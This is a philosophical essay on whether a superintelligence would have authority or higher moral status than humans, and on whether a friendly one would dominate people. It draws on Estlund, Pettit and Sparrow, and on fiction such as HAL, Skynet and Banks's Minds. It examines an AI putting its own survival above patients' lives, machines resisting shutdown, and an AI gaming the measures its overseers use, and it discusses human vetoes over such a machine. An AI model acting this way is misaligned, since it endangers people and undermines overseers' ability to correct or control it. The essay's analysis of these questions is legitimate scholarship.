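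Lincoln opposed slavery but did not conclude that everyone should have equal political power. In *Fragment of Abraham Lincoln to James N. Brown*, written in October 1858, he says that the word "men" in the Declaration of Independence includes Black people, but also that he has denied intending to bring about social and political equality between the races. It is therefore at least logically consistent to oppose slavery and think that some people should have more say in government than others.

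### Experts and bosses

The philosopher David Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, finds a gap in the case for government by those who know best. He divides the case into three claims:

1. Some political questions have correct answers.
2. Some people know more of these answers than others.
3. Their greater knowledge justifies giving them authority over everyone else.

Estlund accepts that there are correct answers and that some people know more of them, but he denies that this knowledge gives them authority. He defines authority as the moral power to require people to do things by telling them to, and he calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. A surgeon usually knows better than her patient whether he should have an operation, but her right to operate comes mainly from his consent. If he refuses, her expertise doesn't entitle her to operate.

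In *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund illustrates the problem with the idea that whoever knows what should be done may make and enforce the laws. On this view, Catholics would have a right to rule if they were correct, and if they were powerful enough, they could decide for us whether they were. This seems wrong even to many people who have no quarrel with Catholicism, and the argument is no better if we replace Catholics with economists or machines.

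Estlund was replying to the economist Bryan Caplan, who answered in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a much more satisfactory reason for being boss than "because there are more of us". Estlund doesn't argue that the majority should rule because it is larger, though Caplan would have a good point if these were the only two reasons. He thinks political power needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, which excludes crazy or vicious ones. Reasonable people disagree about who the experts are, so expertise cannot provide one.

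He thinks democracy can provide one, as long as it makes better decisions than tossing a coin. He compares it to a jury trial. Juries are sometimes wrong, but a jailer may not release a prisoner just because he privately believes the verdict was mistaken. The verdict is binding partly because trials are good at separating the guilty from the innocent, and most people can see that they are. A detective who was never wrong would be more accurate, but he couldn't lock people up on his own authority if reasonable people doubted him.

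A superintelligence might remove much of this doubt. If it had correctly predicted the effects of every new tax for fifty years, it would be unreasonable to ignore its next prediction. But people could still reasonably disagree with it about whether a tax that slowed growth was worth it to help the poor. They could also worry that it had hidden faults, much as Estlund worries that educated voters might share a bias nobody has thought to check for. Such a record would give the superintelligence a strong claim to be consulted on everything, and perhaps to manage some technical matters. Even then, its authority would come from a justification that people could reasonably accept, not directly from its intelligence.

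### Keeping out the incompetent

Jason Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, agrees that being an expert doesn't entitle anyone to be boss, but he thinks incompetent people shouldn't be bosses either. He imagines three juries that convict a defendant. One paid no attention to the trial, another relied on bizarre conspiracy theories, and the third convicted the man for being a Muslim. Enforcing any of these verdicts would be unjust. Brennan concludes that people have a right not to have their lives, liberty or property taken away by incompetent or morally unreasonable decisions, and applies this to elections as well as trials.

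Brennan thinks voting gives people a little power over everyone else, as well as some control over their own lives. Each voter in an electorate of *n* people has 1/*n* of the total authority, and he thinks the others may ask why an ignorant person should have even that much. He suggests requiring people to pass an exam before they can vote. He grants, for the sake of argument, that any such exam would be somewhat unjust, because reasonable people could object to wherever it drew the line. But a voting age also draws an arbitrary line, excluding some seventeen-year-olds who are better informed than their parents, and hardly anyone considers this a terrible injustice.

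Brennan admits that a ruling party might rig the examination and that nobody knows how well such a system would work. He proposes trying it on a small scale, in a state such as New Hampshire. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Return of the Philosopher King?*, a draft from his book *Against Democracy*, also considers letting a body of competent people veto laws but not make them. He agrees with Plato that philosopher kings would govern better than a democracy, but also with Aristotle that there aren't any. An office with that much power would attract people who wanted to abuse it.

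The comparison with juries is imperfect. A court can easily find twelve attentive people, whereas a fair examination for millions of voters would be expensive and tempting to manipulate. One bad juror can also do far more harm to a defendant than one bad voter can to a citizen.

Brennan's principle would not hand power to a superintelligence merely because humans looked incompetent beside it. The principle requires competent decisions, not the best possible ones. A patient can complain if his surgeon is incompetent, but not if the surgeon is only the second best in the country. Human voters who were competent before a superintelligence existed would still be competent afterwards.

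They might become so gradually, because standards rise as better methods appear. A doctor who practised today as good doctors did in 1850 would lose his licence. If a superintelligence could reliably show which policies would cause a famine, voters who refused to look at its findings would be like the jury that ignored the trial. Brennan's principle could then require humans to use the superintelligence's advice, though it would not require them to obey. The principle would also disqualify a superintelligence that was morally unreasonable.

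### Itself or five humans

A being might matter more morally than humans do even if it has no right to give orders. A being has moral status if its interests matter morally for their own sake, and philosophers disagree about whether some beings have more moral status than others.

Imagine that a storm has damaged a power station. A superintelligence can send the remaining electricity either to the computer it runs on or to a hospital ward where five people depend on ventilators. If the computer loses power, the superintelligence will cease to exist. Nobody else can help.

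Peter Singer, in *Animal Liberation* (1975), quotes Jefferson's remark that Newton's superior understanding did not make him lord of other people. Singer uses it to support the principle of equal consideration of interests, which holds that similar interests count equally, whoever has them. A pig's pain matters as much as an equally bad pain in a professor. On this principle, a superintelligence that must choose between saving itself and saving five patients should compare what it and the patients would lose. If it made a backup this morning, it would lose only a few hours, and it should save the patients. If it isn't conscious, on Singer's view it has no interests. But if it would otherwise enjoy thousands of years of extraordinary happiness, it might have more to lose than all five patients together.

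Allen Buchanan thinks that moral status has a threshold. Any being that can act for reasons and answer to others for what it does is a person, and all persons have the same status. Further intelligence makes no difference, just as someone who got full marks in his driving test has no more right to use the road than someone who barely passed. On this view, the superintelligence and the five patients are six persons of equal status, which favours saving the five. Many people think that nobody has to die to save strangers, so the superintelligence might be allowed to save itself, but it could not justify this by claiming to be worth more than a patient.

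Shelly Kagan, in *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), argues that status comes in degrees and depends on a being's mental capacities. A harm to a being of higher status counts for more than an equal harm to one of lower status. If status works as a simple multiplier, the superintelligence should save itself when

its status × its loss > 5 × human status × loss to each human

Suppose each human has a status of 1 and would lose 1, while the superintelligence has a status of 3 and would lose 2.

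| View | Weight of the five humans | Weight of the superintelligence | Whom it has more reason to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal consideration | 5 | 2 | The humans |
| Equal status above a threshold | Five persons | One person | The humans, though it may be allowed to save itself |
| Graded status | 5 | 6 | Itself |

The numbers are invented. If the superintelligence had a status of 2 instead of 3, its loss would have a weight of 4, and it should save the humans even on a graded view. If it would lose more than 5, it should save itself even on the principle of equal consideration, so treating interests equally doesn't guarantee an outcome that favors humans.

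Now suppose that the electricity is already reaching the ward, and that the superintelligence can survive only by cutting it off. Doing so would be killing the patients, not just failing to save them. Most people believe that humans are inviolable, meaning that nobody may kill one of them merely because it would do more good overall. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive disability and cognitive enhancement*, considers how this belief fits with what people think about animals and about humans whose abilities had been greatly enhanced. He thinks the possibility of enhancement makes some inconsistencies in common beliefs worse, but also that it can help us understand why we are inviolable. It might help because, if the most intelligent person in history were born tomorrow, killing anyone else would be no easier to justify. That suggests our inviolability doesn't depend on being the most intelligent.

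Nicholas Agar (2012) argues that "post-persons", beings with a higher moral status than persons, are possible and that it would be wrong to risk creating them. Post-persons might be entitled to sacrifice ordinary people in an emergency, and perhaps also for a very large benefit to themselves. If he is right, a superintelligence might be allowed to sacrifice people in these cases, for example by turning off their ventilators.

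Agar rejects Buchanan's view that there is no status above personhood. If persons have a higher status than pigs, it is fair to ask why there couldn't be a status above persons. We might not be able to say what it consists in, but a pig couldn't say what makes someone a person either. This shows at most that we can't rule out a higher status. Pigs can't understand many things, such as mortgages, but understanding them doesn't give anyone a higher status. Someone who cites a superior capacity to justify turning off a ventilator needs to say what that capacity is and why it matters so much.

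Higher moral status would not bring authority in any case. A triage nurse has authority over everyone in the waiting room, though her life is worth no more than theirs. A man in a coma has full moral status but can't give orders to anyone. If a superintelligence counted for three times as much as a human, people might have to save it first in a fire, but they would still not have to obey it.

### If people may eat pigs

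Some people think that humans would have no right to complain about a superintelligence that used them. Their argument is about consistency:

1. Humans may kill and use pigs.
2. They may do so because they are much more intelligent than pigs.
3. A superintelligence would be much more intelligent than humans.
4. So a superintelligence may kill and use humans.

There are several ways to escape the conclusion, and each has a cost:

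- Somebody could deny that humans may kill and use pigs. This is the simplest escape and closest to Singer's own view, but it means giving up bacon, leather and many medical experiments.
- Somebody could say, with Buchanan, that humans are above the threshold for full moral status and pigs are below it. But some humans have severe cognitive disabilities and will never have greater mental abilities than a pig. As McMahan explains, philosophers brought these people into the debate because nearly everyone believes that they are as inviolable as other humans. If the threshold is low enough to include them all on the basis of their abilities, it will include pigs too.
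- Somebody could say that what matters is belonging to the human species. This protects every human, but a superintelligence could equally say that what matters is being a machine. If each group may favour its own members, so may the machines.
- Somebody could say that humans, unlike pigs, can make agreements with a superintelligence and keep them. But babies can't make agreements, and the superintelligence might have no use for ours.
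- Somebody could accept Kagan's graded view, on which pigs matter less than people but still matter. A superintelligence could then put its interests above similar human ones, but it could not treat humans as if they counted for nothing. The cost is admitting that humans have a lower status than some possible beings, and that pigs already deserve much better treatment than they get on most farms.

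One could also accept the conclusion that more intelligent machines would have a right to farm us. Ross Quillian might have accepted it, since he told Darrach that his loyalties went to intelligent life in any medium, but siding with intelligent machines in a war is not quite the same as granting them that right.

The claim that humans' greater intelligence justifies their use of pigs is the weakest part of the argument. People's treatment of animals is only loosely related to the animals' intelligence, and hardly anyone thinks it would be acceptable to farm the least intelligent humans. Intelligence may affect how much a being has to lose, for example because it has plans that death would interrupt. But humans would still have their plans after a superintelligence arrived, however simple those plans looked to it.

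Even if someone could find no relevant difference between people using pigs and a superintelligence using people, consistency would not make the latter right. A burglar whose own house is burgled is in no position to complain, but the second burglar has still done wrong. Consistency requires only giving up one of two beliefs, either that people may use pigs or that a superintelligence may not use people. Most of us are far more certain that farming humans would be wrong than that farming pigs is right, so the belief about pigs is the one to reconsider.

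### Hume's powerless creatures

David Hume imagined creatures that were rational but powerless, and thought we would owe them kindness but not justice. In his view, justice exists because beings of roughly equal power all gain from keeping its rules, and he called our relation to the creatures one of command and obedience, not society. His argument suggests another reason why a superior mind might owe humans nothing as a matter of right, though that reason is its greater power and has little to do with its intelligence.

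Hume's view does not support rule by the intelligent. It implies that if people kept a superintelligence in a vault, where it could neither help nor hurt them, they would owe it no justice, however brilliant it was.

Hume thought humans already stood in this relation to animals. He wrote that Europeans had been tempted to imagine they stood in the same relation to Native Americans, and had thrown off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. In many nations, he added, men had reduced women to a similar slavery, though women usually had enough influence over men to gain a share of their rights.

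The obvious objection is that people don't lose their rights by becoming helpless. A man who robs his paralysed neighbour treats him unjustly, even though the neighbour can't resist. Hume's defenders can say that the neighbour belongs to a society in which other people will object on his behalf. That reply would fail if a superintelligence had made everyone equally powerless. If it then switched off the five ventilators to save itself, it would be inhumane by Hume's standard but not unjust, and the patients would have to rely on its sympathy, which it might not have.

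## Living under a benevolent superior

Suppose the superintelligence does have sympathy for the patients and lets them keep the electricity. It looks after everyone else just as well, and people live longer and more pleasantly than ever. On the philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, something could still be badly wrong, because people would have all this only as long as the machine wanted them to.

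### The kindly master

The ancient Romans discussed a slave whose master is gentle and so gullible that the slave can do nearly anything he likes. In Persuasion's interview *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, Pettit explains that the Romans still thought this man unfree, because he did as he liked only with his master's permission. American colonists made a similar complaint in the 1760s, when Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax the colonists hated, but also declared that it had the right to impose such taxes whenever it wished.

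On the definition that Sparrow takes from Pettit's 1997 book *Republicanism*, one agent dominates another to the extent that three things are true:

1. It is able to interfere with the other.
2. It can do so on an arbitrary basis.
3. The interference would affect choices that the other could otherwise make.

Interference is "arbitrary" here if it depends only on the will of whoever interferes, so that nothing forces him to respect the interests of those affected, as they see them. It need not be random or unkind. An employer who can sack a clerk whenever he likes has arbitrary power over her, even if he agonises over every dismissal. He has much less if he has to justify the dismissal to a tribunal.

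Simpson (2017) points out in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that Pettit later replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled". Suppose you give a friend the key to your drinks cabinet and tell her to return it only 24 hours after you ask for it. When she makes you wait, she interferes with your choice but doesn't dominate you, because you set the terms. If she ignored your instructions and kept the key to protect your liver, she would dominate you in this one matter despite her good intentions.

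In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit compares his view of freedom with those of Thomas Hobbes and Isaiah Berlin. Hobbes thought a man lost his freedom only when something stopped him from doing what he wanted. Berlin saw that, on this view, a prisoner could free himself by learning to enjoy prison. He thought freedom requires every door to be open, including those a person doesn't want to go through. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut them.

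He also proposes an "eyeball test". People are free if they can look one another in the eye without having good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere. The test depends on whether they have such a reason, not on how they feel, so a timid man who is afraid of harmless neighbours still counts as free. A slave does not, even if he defiantly looks his master in the eye.

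To dominate someone, in the ordinary sense, is to control him without regard to his interests, and the kindly master doesn't do that to his slave. So a superintelligence that would dominate us in Pettit's sense wouldn't necessarily treat us badly.

### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow applies Pettit's theory to a friendly superintelligence:

1. A superintelligence could interfere in nearly any human choice.
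2. Nobody could stop it, so whether it interfered would be up to the machine alone.
3. An agent with this power over people dominates them, even if it never uses the power.
4. People are not free while something dominates them.
5. So even a friendly superintelligence would make people unfree.

Sparrow takes the first two claims from writers such as Bostrom, who think a superintelligence could defeat human attempts to limit its power. He addresses his argument to people who believe this and hope to solve the problem by making the machine friendly. He thinks that if its friendliness is all that protects us, we have already lost our freedom.

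Sparrow argues that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, because power that serves people's interests is compatible with their freedom only if they could resist it. He is responding to the objection that a friendly machine would interfere only in our interests, so its power wouldn't be arbitrary. Suppose the machine bans mountaineering because too many climbers die. A climber may think a dangerous life on mountains is better than a long one at sea level, and she may even persuade the machine. But if she can't, she has no way to appeal to a court or vote out a government.

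Another objection is that the machine might ask us what we want and then carry out our decisions, as a civil service does. Sparrow agrees that AI can often help people achieve their own goals. But he thinks a government must do more than listen to its citizens and give them reasons. Citizens who aren't convinced must also be able to stop it, as a last resort by overthrowing it. A king with the only army would still dominate his subjects even if he held a referendum before every decision, because he could ignore the result or stop holding referendums.

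Sparrow argues that even if engineers could guarantee that the machine would never want to harm us, we would still be at its mercy as long as it could harm us if it wanted to. For us to be free, it would have to be unable to act against our interests, presumably because its design made it incapable of wanting to. He doubts that people could build such limits into a superintelligence, or that a being with them would be a genuine agent. Fixing its motives permanently would also be dangerous if its idea of our interests were wrong.

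Pettit distinguishes never wanting to do something from being unable to want it. According to Simpson, he accepts that a restraint inside the powerful person can prevent domination if it disables that person as a phobia would. Good character is not enough, because the person might act against it. A machine with an unbreakable mental block against harming people might leave us free, while a machine that was merely very kind would not, and it could be very hard to tell the two apart from the outside.

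Sparrow expects people to behave rather like pets under a friendly superintelligence, working to please it in case it turned against them. He concludes that anyone who thinks AI research might produce a superintelligence should question whether to do the research at all.

### Luck's reply

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, explains why it matters whether Sparrow is right. People board planes although some planes crash, because they will probably arrive safely. But if the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived, they would stay at home whatever the odds. If life under a friendly superintelligence is the best outcome we can hope for, and it is bad, we needn't calculate the odds before deciding not to build one. (Not everyone thinks it is bad. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, has said that we want to be the family pet.)

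Luck restates the argument like this:

1. We should want to be free.
2. If so, we should want nothing to dominate us.
3. If we should want that, we should also hope that no friendly superintelligence exists.
4. So we should hope that no friendly superintelligence exists.

If we replace the superintelligence with God, the same reasoning implies that we should not want God to exist. Luck's argument requires only a God who is at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as the machine, and who might never intervene in the world. Many people would be glad if such a God existed, including some who don't believe that one does. They must either reject a premise or find a relevant difference between God and the machine.

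Luck considers four possible differences and finds that none of them helps:

- God would interfere only for good reasons. But Sparrow has already said that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator.
- God might consult people before sending a flood. But they couldn't remove God from power if they disliked the decision.
- God is unable to want anything immoral, and Sparrow doubts that a machine with such limits would be an agent. But most of us are unable to want to torture a child for fun, and we are still agents.
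- Nobody could look God in the eye as an equal, any more than they could a superintelligence.

Another difference concerns safety more than freedom. The God Luck describes is good by definition, while a machine would be good only if its engineers had succeeded. A woman might be glad to learn that her country's king is wise and generous, yet think it reckless to crown a stranger who seems nice. So a believer can consistently welcome God and oppose building the machine. But this believer objects to the machine because it might not be benevolent, whereas Sparrow claims we should object even if it is.

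Luck ends by comparing two futures. In both, a friendly superintelligence gives humanity marvellous technology, and people become decadent and frightened of losing their luxuries. They decide to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten them. In one future, the machine cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the machine can act against those interests and stops the attack. The second future is clearly better, even though the machine dominates us in it.

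Luck concludes that we should want to be "optimally free" rather than as free as possible. Being optimally free means having as much freedom as we can while something still has the power to intervene when it should. Luck cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some unchecked power over their children, because removing all of it would deprive children of good care and intimacy. Luck claims only that some domination is permissible, not that adults are like children.

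The alien case is less of a problem for Pettit than it first appears. Pettit thinks a free person is entitled only to liberties that everyone can exercise at once, and these don't include exterminating others. Police who stop a murder don't dominate the murderer if they answer to a public that includes him. In Luck's story, though, the public itself wants to kill the aliens, and would overrule the machine to do so if it could. To prevent this, the aliens would have to share control of the machine, which might be hard to arrange in time. The case shows that a power humans cannot veto could prevent something terrible, but it only assumes that such a power would step in only when it should.

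### The weakest premise

Luck rejects the premise that we should want to be free, at least if that means completely free. The second premise, that anyone who should want freedom should want nothing to dominate him, seems weaker. We can want to be free but want other things more. A castaway on a rock with no fresh water should be glad to see a ship, although the captain will have almost total power over him until they reach port, because he values his life more than his freedom.

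Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets, and Pettit accepts that freedom is not the only thing of value. So Sparrow's argument shows that we would lose something important under a friendly superintelligence, but not that the loss would always be too great.

How bad it would be to live under a benevolent superior depends on what is wrong with having a kindly master. The master's kindness might end, and the slave may spend his days studying the master's moods. Both problems depend on uncertainty, so a slave who knew that his master would never change would not need to flatter him. He would still have a lower standing than his master, and people disagree about how much this matters when nothing else is wrong.

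Some would deny that such a person is unfree. The philosopher Jonah Goldwater defends the view that freedom is the absence of interference, and argues that supposed cases of unfreedom without interference do involve it. For example, one could say that a slave with a kindly owner still can't leave town, because other people would catch him and bring him back. If Goldwater is right, a superintelligence that left people alone would leave them free. One that watched everybody and might step in at any moment would be a harder case.

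A master who cared about his slave's freedom would presumably free him, so a benevolent superintelligence might try to give up its power. But good intentions may not be enough. Before John Stuart Mill married Harriet Taylor in 1851, he wrote a formal protest against the powers that English law gave husbands. He had no legal way to give them up, so he could only promise never to use them. According to Persuasion, when Pettit began teaching in America, he was shocked by how much power he had over his students and told them that an independent examiner would review any mark they thought unfair. This worked because someone else could act as examiner. A superintelligence that promised to respect our freedom would be more like Mill unless someone could hold it to the promise.

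One participant in the discussion of *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* asks why we should bind a benevolent, superintelligent ruler with rules. The participant argues that we need rules mostly because we can't fully trust governments, and that any fixed rule will sometimes give the wrong result. This would be a good argument if we knew the ruler was benevolent, but rules also help us find out whether it is. If a ruler may break any rule whenever it has a good reason, people who can't follow its reasoning can't tell a justified exception from an abuse.

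### Checks, divided power and a veto

In Pettit's sense, a superior being dominates others if it has much greater power than they do and nobody can check that power, even if it feels no contempt or ill will and has no wish to rule. Intelligence matters only if it creates this gap in power. A prince with an army dominates his subjects even if they are much more intelligent than he is, and a genius doesn't dominate her neighbours if they can take her to court.

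*Digital Domination* (2025) argues for applying this idea of liberty to AI because other ideas of freedom overlook important kinds of unfreedom. The idea could apply to quite simple systems. If a bank's software approves everyone's loans, but the bank could change the rules overnight without explanation, it has arbitrary power over its customers even if it has never refused one of them.

Bales observes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that most discussions of takeover try to show that AI systems might seize vast power, but that showing humans would lose theirs requires a further argument. On Pettit's theory, people could lose their freedom even if they became able to do more than before. A superintelligence might give everyone cheap energy and cures for most diseases, but it would still dominate them if it could take these away whenever it liked.

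People would escape this kind of domination if they kept a veto they could use in practice. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, imagines giving a superintelligence a limited job, such as checking that countries obey a treaty. Its authority would need regular renewal, and human institutions could suspend or dissolve it. Rost argues that this right to overrule the machine would prevent domination only if people also had the practical ability to use it.

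Central banks show what that ability involves. Legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's governors and replace them. Even if the bank explains its decisions badly, the other checks still work. But Rost points out that all of these checks depend on overseers being able to judge the bank's performance for themselves. If a machine were so far ahead of its overseers that they could no longer judge its performance, the checks would all weaken at once.

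Rost argues that a superintelligence could anticipate and influence the measures people used to judge it. That would make it harder to judge by results than a plumber, whom someone who knows nothing about boilers can still sack if the house stays cold. People might also give up control without the machine breaking any rule. Each time it did a job well, legislatures would have a reason to give it another, and in a crisis they might let it exceed its powers and approve this afterwards. Power that lapses unless people renew it is safer than power they have to take back, but only if the machine can't act after its power lapses.

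Rost also suggests dividing power among several superintelligences that check one another. A case Simpson invented for another purpose shows a difficulty with this. Three masters live near a slave, and any two of them could overpower him together, but none could alone. One wants to hurt him, but the other two refuse to help, so he is safe only because of their goodwill. Simpson argues that he would be no freer if all three were kind, since two of them could still change their minds. If the masters were superintelligences, humans would be in the slave's position.

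Simpson uses the case to argue that nobody could ever be free on Pettit's theory. Everyone lives among people who could form a gang, and citizens strong enough to restrain their government are strong enough to overpower any one of their neighbours. If Simpson is right, a superintelligence could hardly take away a freedom that nobody has ever had. Pettit answers that citizens need general support to act and could gather it only for complaints against the government, so their power doesn't let them dominate individuals. This seems too hopeful, since crowds have often turned on unpopular minorities.

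Domination comes in degrees. Pettit says that the degree depends partly on how difficult or dangerous it is for the powerful to interfere. Someone who wants to raise a mob has to persuade many people, some of whom may report him to the police, whereas a single superintelligence would only have to change its mind. Several machines might find it hard to combine against us if they had different makers and conflicting goals, though copies of one system might find it easy. Dividing power among machines would protect people best if people held the deciding vote, so that no machine could get its way against the others without human support.

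Simpson concludes that freedom always depends partly on the decency of other people. If he is right, the benevolence of a superintelligence would matter to our freedom as well as our comfort. But a society can remain free when some of its members turn cruel, because others can restrain them, whereas nobody could restrain an unchecked superintelligence.

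## Fictional cases as arguments

Nobody has yet lived under a superintelligence, so people arguing about what that would be like often cite novels and films. Pessimists may mention Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films, and optimists the Minds in Iain M. Banks's novels. Neither exists, so it is reasonable to ask what such examples could prove.

### From Wells to Skynet

In the first chapter of H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898), the narrator says that Martian minds are to ours as ours are to those of animals, and calls them "vast and cool and unsympathetic". The Martians land in southern England, kill people with heat-rays and poisonous smoke, and live on the blood of those they catch. One character expects them to keep a few people as pets. The narrator believes that they regard us as inferior animals, and he asks readers to remember what European settlers did to the Tasmanians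 before judging the Martians. (He says the settlers wiped the Tasmanians out, but their descendants still live there.) He never talks to a Martian, so he is only guessing that they feel contempt.

Wells's Martians invade because their planet is cooling and they need a warmer one, not because they are intelligent. The narrator thinks this need has made them more intelligent and more callous. He later suggests that they may descend from beings like us whose brains grew at the expense of their bodies, and that a brain without a body would lose the emotions that come with having one. On either explanation, an equally intelligent species with a comfortable planet and bodies like ours might have been much kinder.

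The hero of Voltaire's *Micromégas* is about 120,000 feet tall and comes from a planet orbiting the star Sirius. According to The Public Domain Review's *Micromégas by Voltaire (1752)*, he got into trouble at home for writing a treatise on insects. He travels to Earth with a friend from Saturn who is 6,000 feet tall. At first the two giants can't believe that anything as small as a human could be intelligent, but then they talk to a shipload of philosophers and find them cleverer than expected. When Micromégas hears that humans are slaughtering one another over a patch of mud, he is angry enough to think of crushing the armies underfoot, but then he feels pity instead. Both giants laugh helplessly at a theologian who tells them that the universe was made for mankind. Micromégas objects to human cruelty and vanity, not to human stupidity, and he leaves without trying to rule anybody.

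Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science Fiction, July 1947) is about machines that mean well. Mr Underhill is selling clumsy household androids in a small town when sleek robots called humanoids arrive from another planet. Their Prime Directive is to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. One asks Underhill to sign over his business and, when he refuses, tells him that he has no choice. Another stops him for driving through a red light and says that humanoids will soon do all the driving because it is too dangerous for people.

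The humanoids think they are superior and give reasons, such as sharing a single brain that never sleeps or forgets. But they are always polite, and one assures Underhill that they cannot injure anybody except to prevent a greater injury to someone else. By the end, they have banned nearly every pleasure that carries any risk, and they operate on the brains of people who are still unhappy. They even do this to their inventor after he tries to destroy them. Kirkus Reviews describes them as enforcing their directive "gently, impartially, and implacably".

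In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship. When HAL wrongly reports that a part is about to fail, the astronauts Dave Bowman and Frank Poole discuss disconnecting it. HAL reads their lips through a window, then kills Poole and three hibernating colleagues. It refuses to let Bowman back into the ship because he might jeopardise the mission. Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the script with Kubrick, explained in a later novel that HAL had orders to hide the mission's purpose from the crew, which conflicted with its basic function of giving accurate information. HAL tells an interviewer that it enjoys working with people, and the worst it says about them is that they make mistakes.

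Skynet, in James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) and *Terminator 2* (1991), is an American defence system that becomes self-aware. Its operators panic and try to switch it off, so it starts a nuclear war and then builds machines to hunt down the survivors. These two films show hardly anything of what Skynet feels, though people often cite it as the typical malevolent machine. A soldier from the future says only that it saw all people as a threat. Its reason for attacking is closer to that of Stuart Russell's coffee robot, which disables a person who might switch it off, than to contempt.

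### The Minds of the Culture

Banks, a Scottish novelist, set most of his science fiction in the Culture, a fictional civilisation of about thirty trillion people and a great many machines. He described it in *A Few Notes on the Culture*, an essay that Ken MacLeod posted online for him in August 1994.

The Minds are the most intelligent AI systems in the Culture. They run its starships and many of its Orbitals, enormous artificial rings where most of its people live. Nobody uses money, because machines can make whatever anyone wants. In Banks's stories, the machines that do the dull work are deliberately made too simple to be conscious. People usually live for three or four centuries and can switch off pain at will. The Culture has no laws. If someone commits murder, it offers him treatment and sends a drone to follow him for life in case he tries to kill again, and other people exclude him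 socially.

Banks gives several reasons why the Minds would look after humans they don't need. For almost all of the Culture's history, AIs have designed other AIs, within broad limits, to want to live, have new experiences and understand things, and to enjoy their own existence. He thinks such a machine would find it mad and boring to fill the universe with copies of itself. In a magazine interview, *In conversation with David Conyers* (2011), he adds that humans give the Minds something to do and, in a way, a reason to live. In another interview, which Roberts (2014) published after Banks's death, he says that the Culture's values, such as empathy and the relief of suffering, belong to sentient beings in general, not just to humans.

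The reason about design seems to support the others. Boredom deters a machine only if the machine cares about being interested, and the Minds care because their designers made them that way. Banks says in the essay that real machines might instead refuse to have anything to do with us, and that the design of their software might make a difference.

Banks encourages readers to see the Minds as superior beings who neither rule harshly nor look down on anyone. Any citizen may propose a vote on anything, and each human or machine affected by the result has one vote. Humans make up most of the population, so they could easily outvote the Minds. The Culture's ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight the Idirans, a fanatically religious species, and those that opposed the war declared themselves neutral and broke away. Anyone may leave the Culture for good, though they lose the use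 of its technology. Most Minds also think it shameful to read a person's thoughts without permission. In *Excession* (1996), one ship does this anyway, and the others avoid it and call it by an obscene nickname.

Banks writes that humans aboard a starship have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". He told Conyers that a human captain giving orders to a ship's AI would be as comical as a flea bossing a human about. But a Mind could find a person's orders comical and still be fond of that person. The Minds in the novels mostly enjoy human company, and even the most arrogant ships at least pretend to listen when their guests suggest a detour to see a supernova.

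Some readers take the word "pets" more seriously. They accept that the Minds look after humans very well, and object that humans could do nothing if the Minds stopped. Humans may win a vote, but machines usually carry out the decision, and a ship's passengers can only make suggestions. No court could make a Mind obey. Other Minds disapprove of the ship that reads people's thoughts, but it keeps its powers and goes on using them, and its victims can't turn to anyone who could stop it.

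The novels offer plenty of support for this reading. Alan Jacobs points out in *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (The New Atlantis, 2009) that the Minds invented the Culture's language, Marain, to shape how people think. When Gurgeh, the hero of *The Player of Games* (1988), visits a cruel empire and speaks its language instead of Marain, a drone notices his personality changing. Gurgeh is there only because a drone recorded him cheating in a game and blackmailed him. At the end the reader learns, though Gurgeh never does, that the two drones were the same one in disguise, working for the Culture's secret service, Special Circumstances. In *Excession*, a group of Minds tricks a brutal species into starting a war so that the Culture can defeat and reform it. Fetlińska, in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*, quotes the critic David Pattie, who says that the humans in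 this book are "subsidiary to the main plot", which the Minds conduct over their heads.

The Culture treats outsiders worse than its own citizens. In *Look to Windward* (2000), it secretly interferes in the politics of the Chelgrians, a species with a strict caste system, and causes a civil war that, by Jacobs's account, kills billions of them. At the end of the book, the Culture sends a machine to assassinate a Chelgrian, and it kills him with great cruelty, although nobody else is there to be frightened by it. Banks told Roberts that the war was a mistake, that the Culture feels horrified and guilty about it, and that what it learned will improve its later decisions. This is less reassuring because the Chelgrians have no way to hold the Culture to account.

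The two readings are consistent on most of what happens in the novels but differ on what counts as domination. The Minds do not dominate most citizens in the ordinary sense, because they care a great deal about what citizens want. They do dominate them in Philip Pettit's sense, because nobody could stop the Minds from interfering. The Culture is therefore a good example of superior minds that are neither harsh nor scornful but still have power over people.

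The Culture is also a poor example of intelligence producing kindness, although people sometimes cite it as one. Banks writes that a few of the Culture's new AI systems have antisocial personalities, and that the Culture offers them redesign, a limited role or exile. Machines that only want to copy themselves occasionally appear in the galaxy, and other civilisations have superintelligences that don't share the Minds' values. In *Look to Windward*, whenever anybody builds an AI with no trace of its makers' culture, it promptly leaves the physical universe. Banks told Roberts that leaving is ultimately selfish. So even in Banks's universe, a superintelligence looks after humans only if it has acquired the right values, much as the orthogonality thesis would suggest.

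| Superior mind | Does it dominate people? | Does it despise them? | What moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wells's Martians | Yes | Probably, in the narrator's opinion | The need for a warmer planet |
| Micromégas | No | No, though he laughs at them | Curiosity |
| The humanoids | Yes | No | A rule about protecting people |
| HAL | Yes, aboard one ship | No sign of it | Its mission and its survival |
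| Skynet | Yes | No sign of it | Its survival |
| The Minds | Citizens, only in Pettit's sense; outsiders, sometimes in the ordinary sense | Rarely | Interest in the universe, and values their designers gave them |

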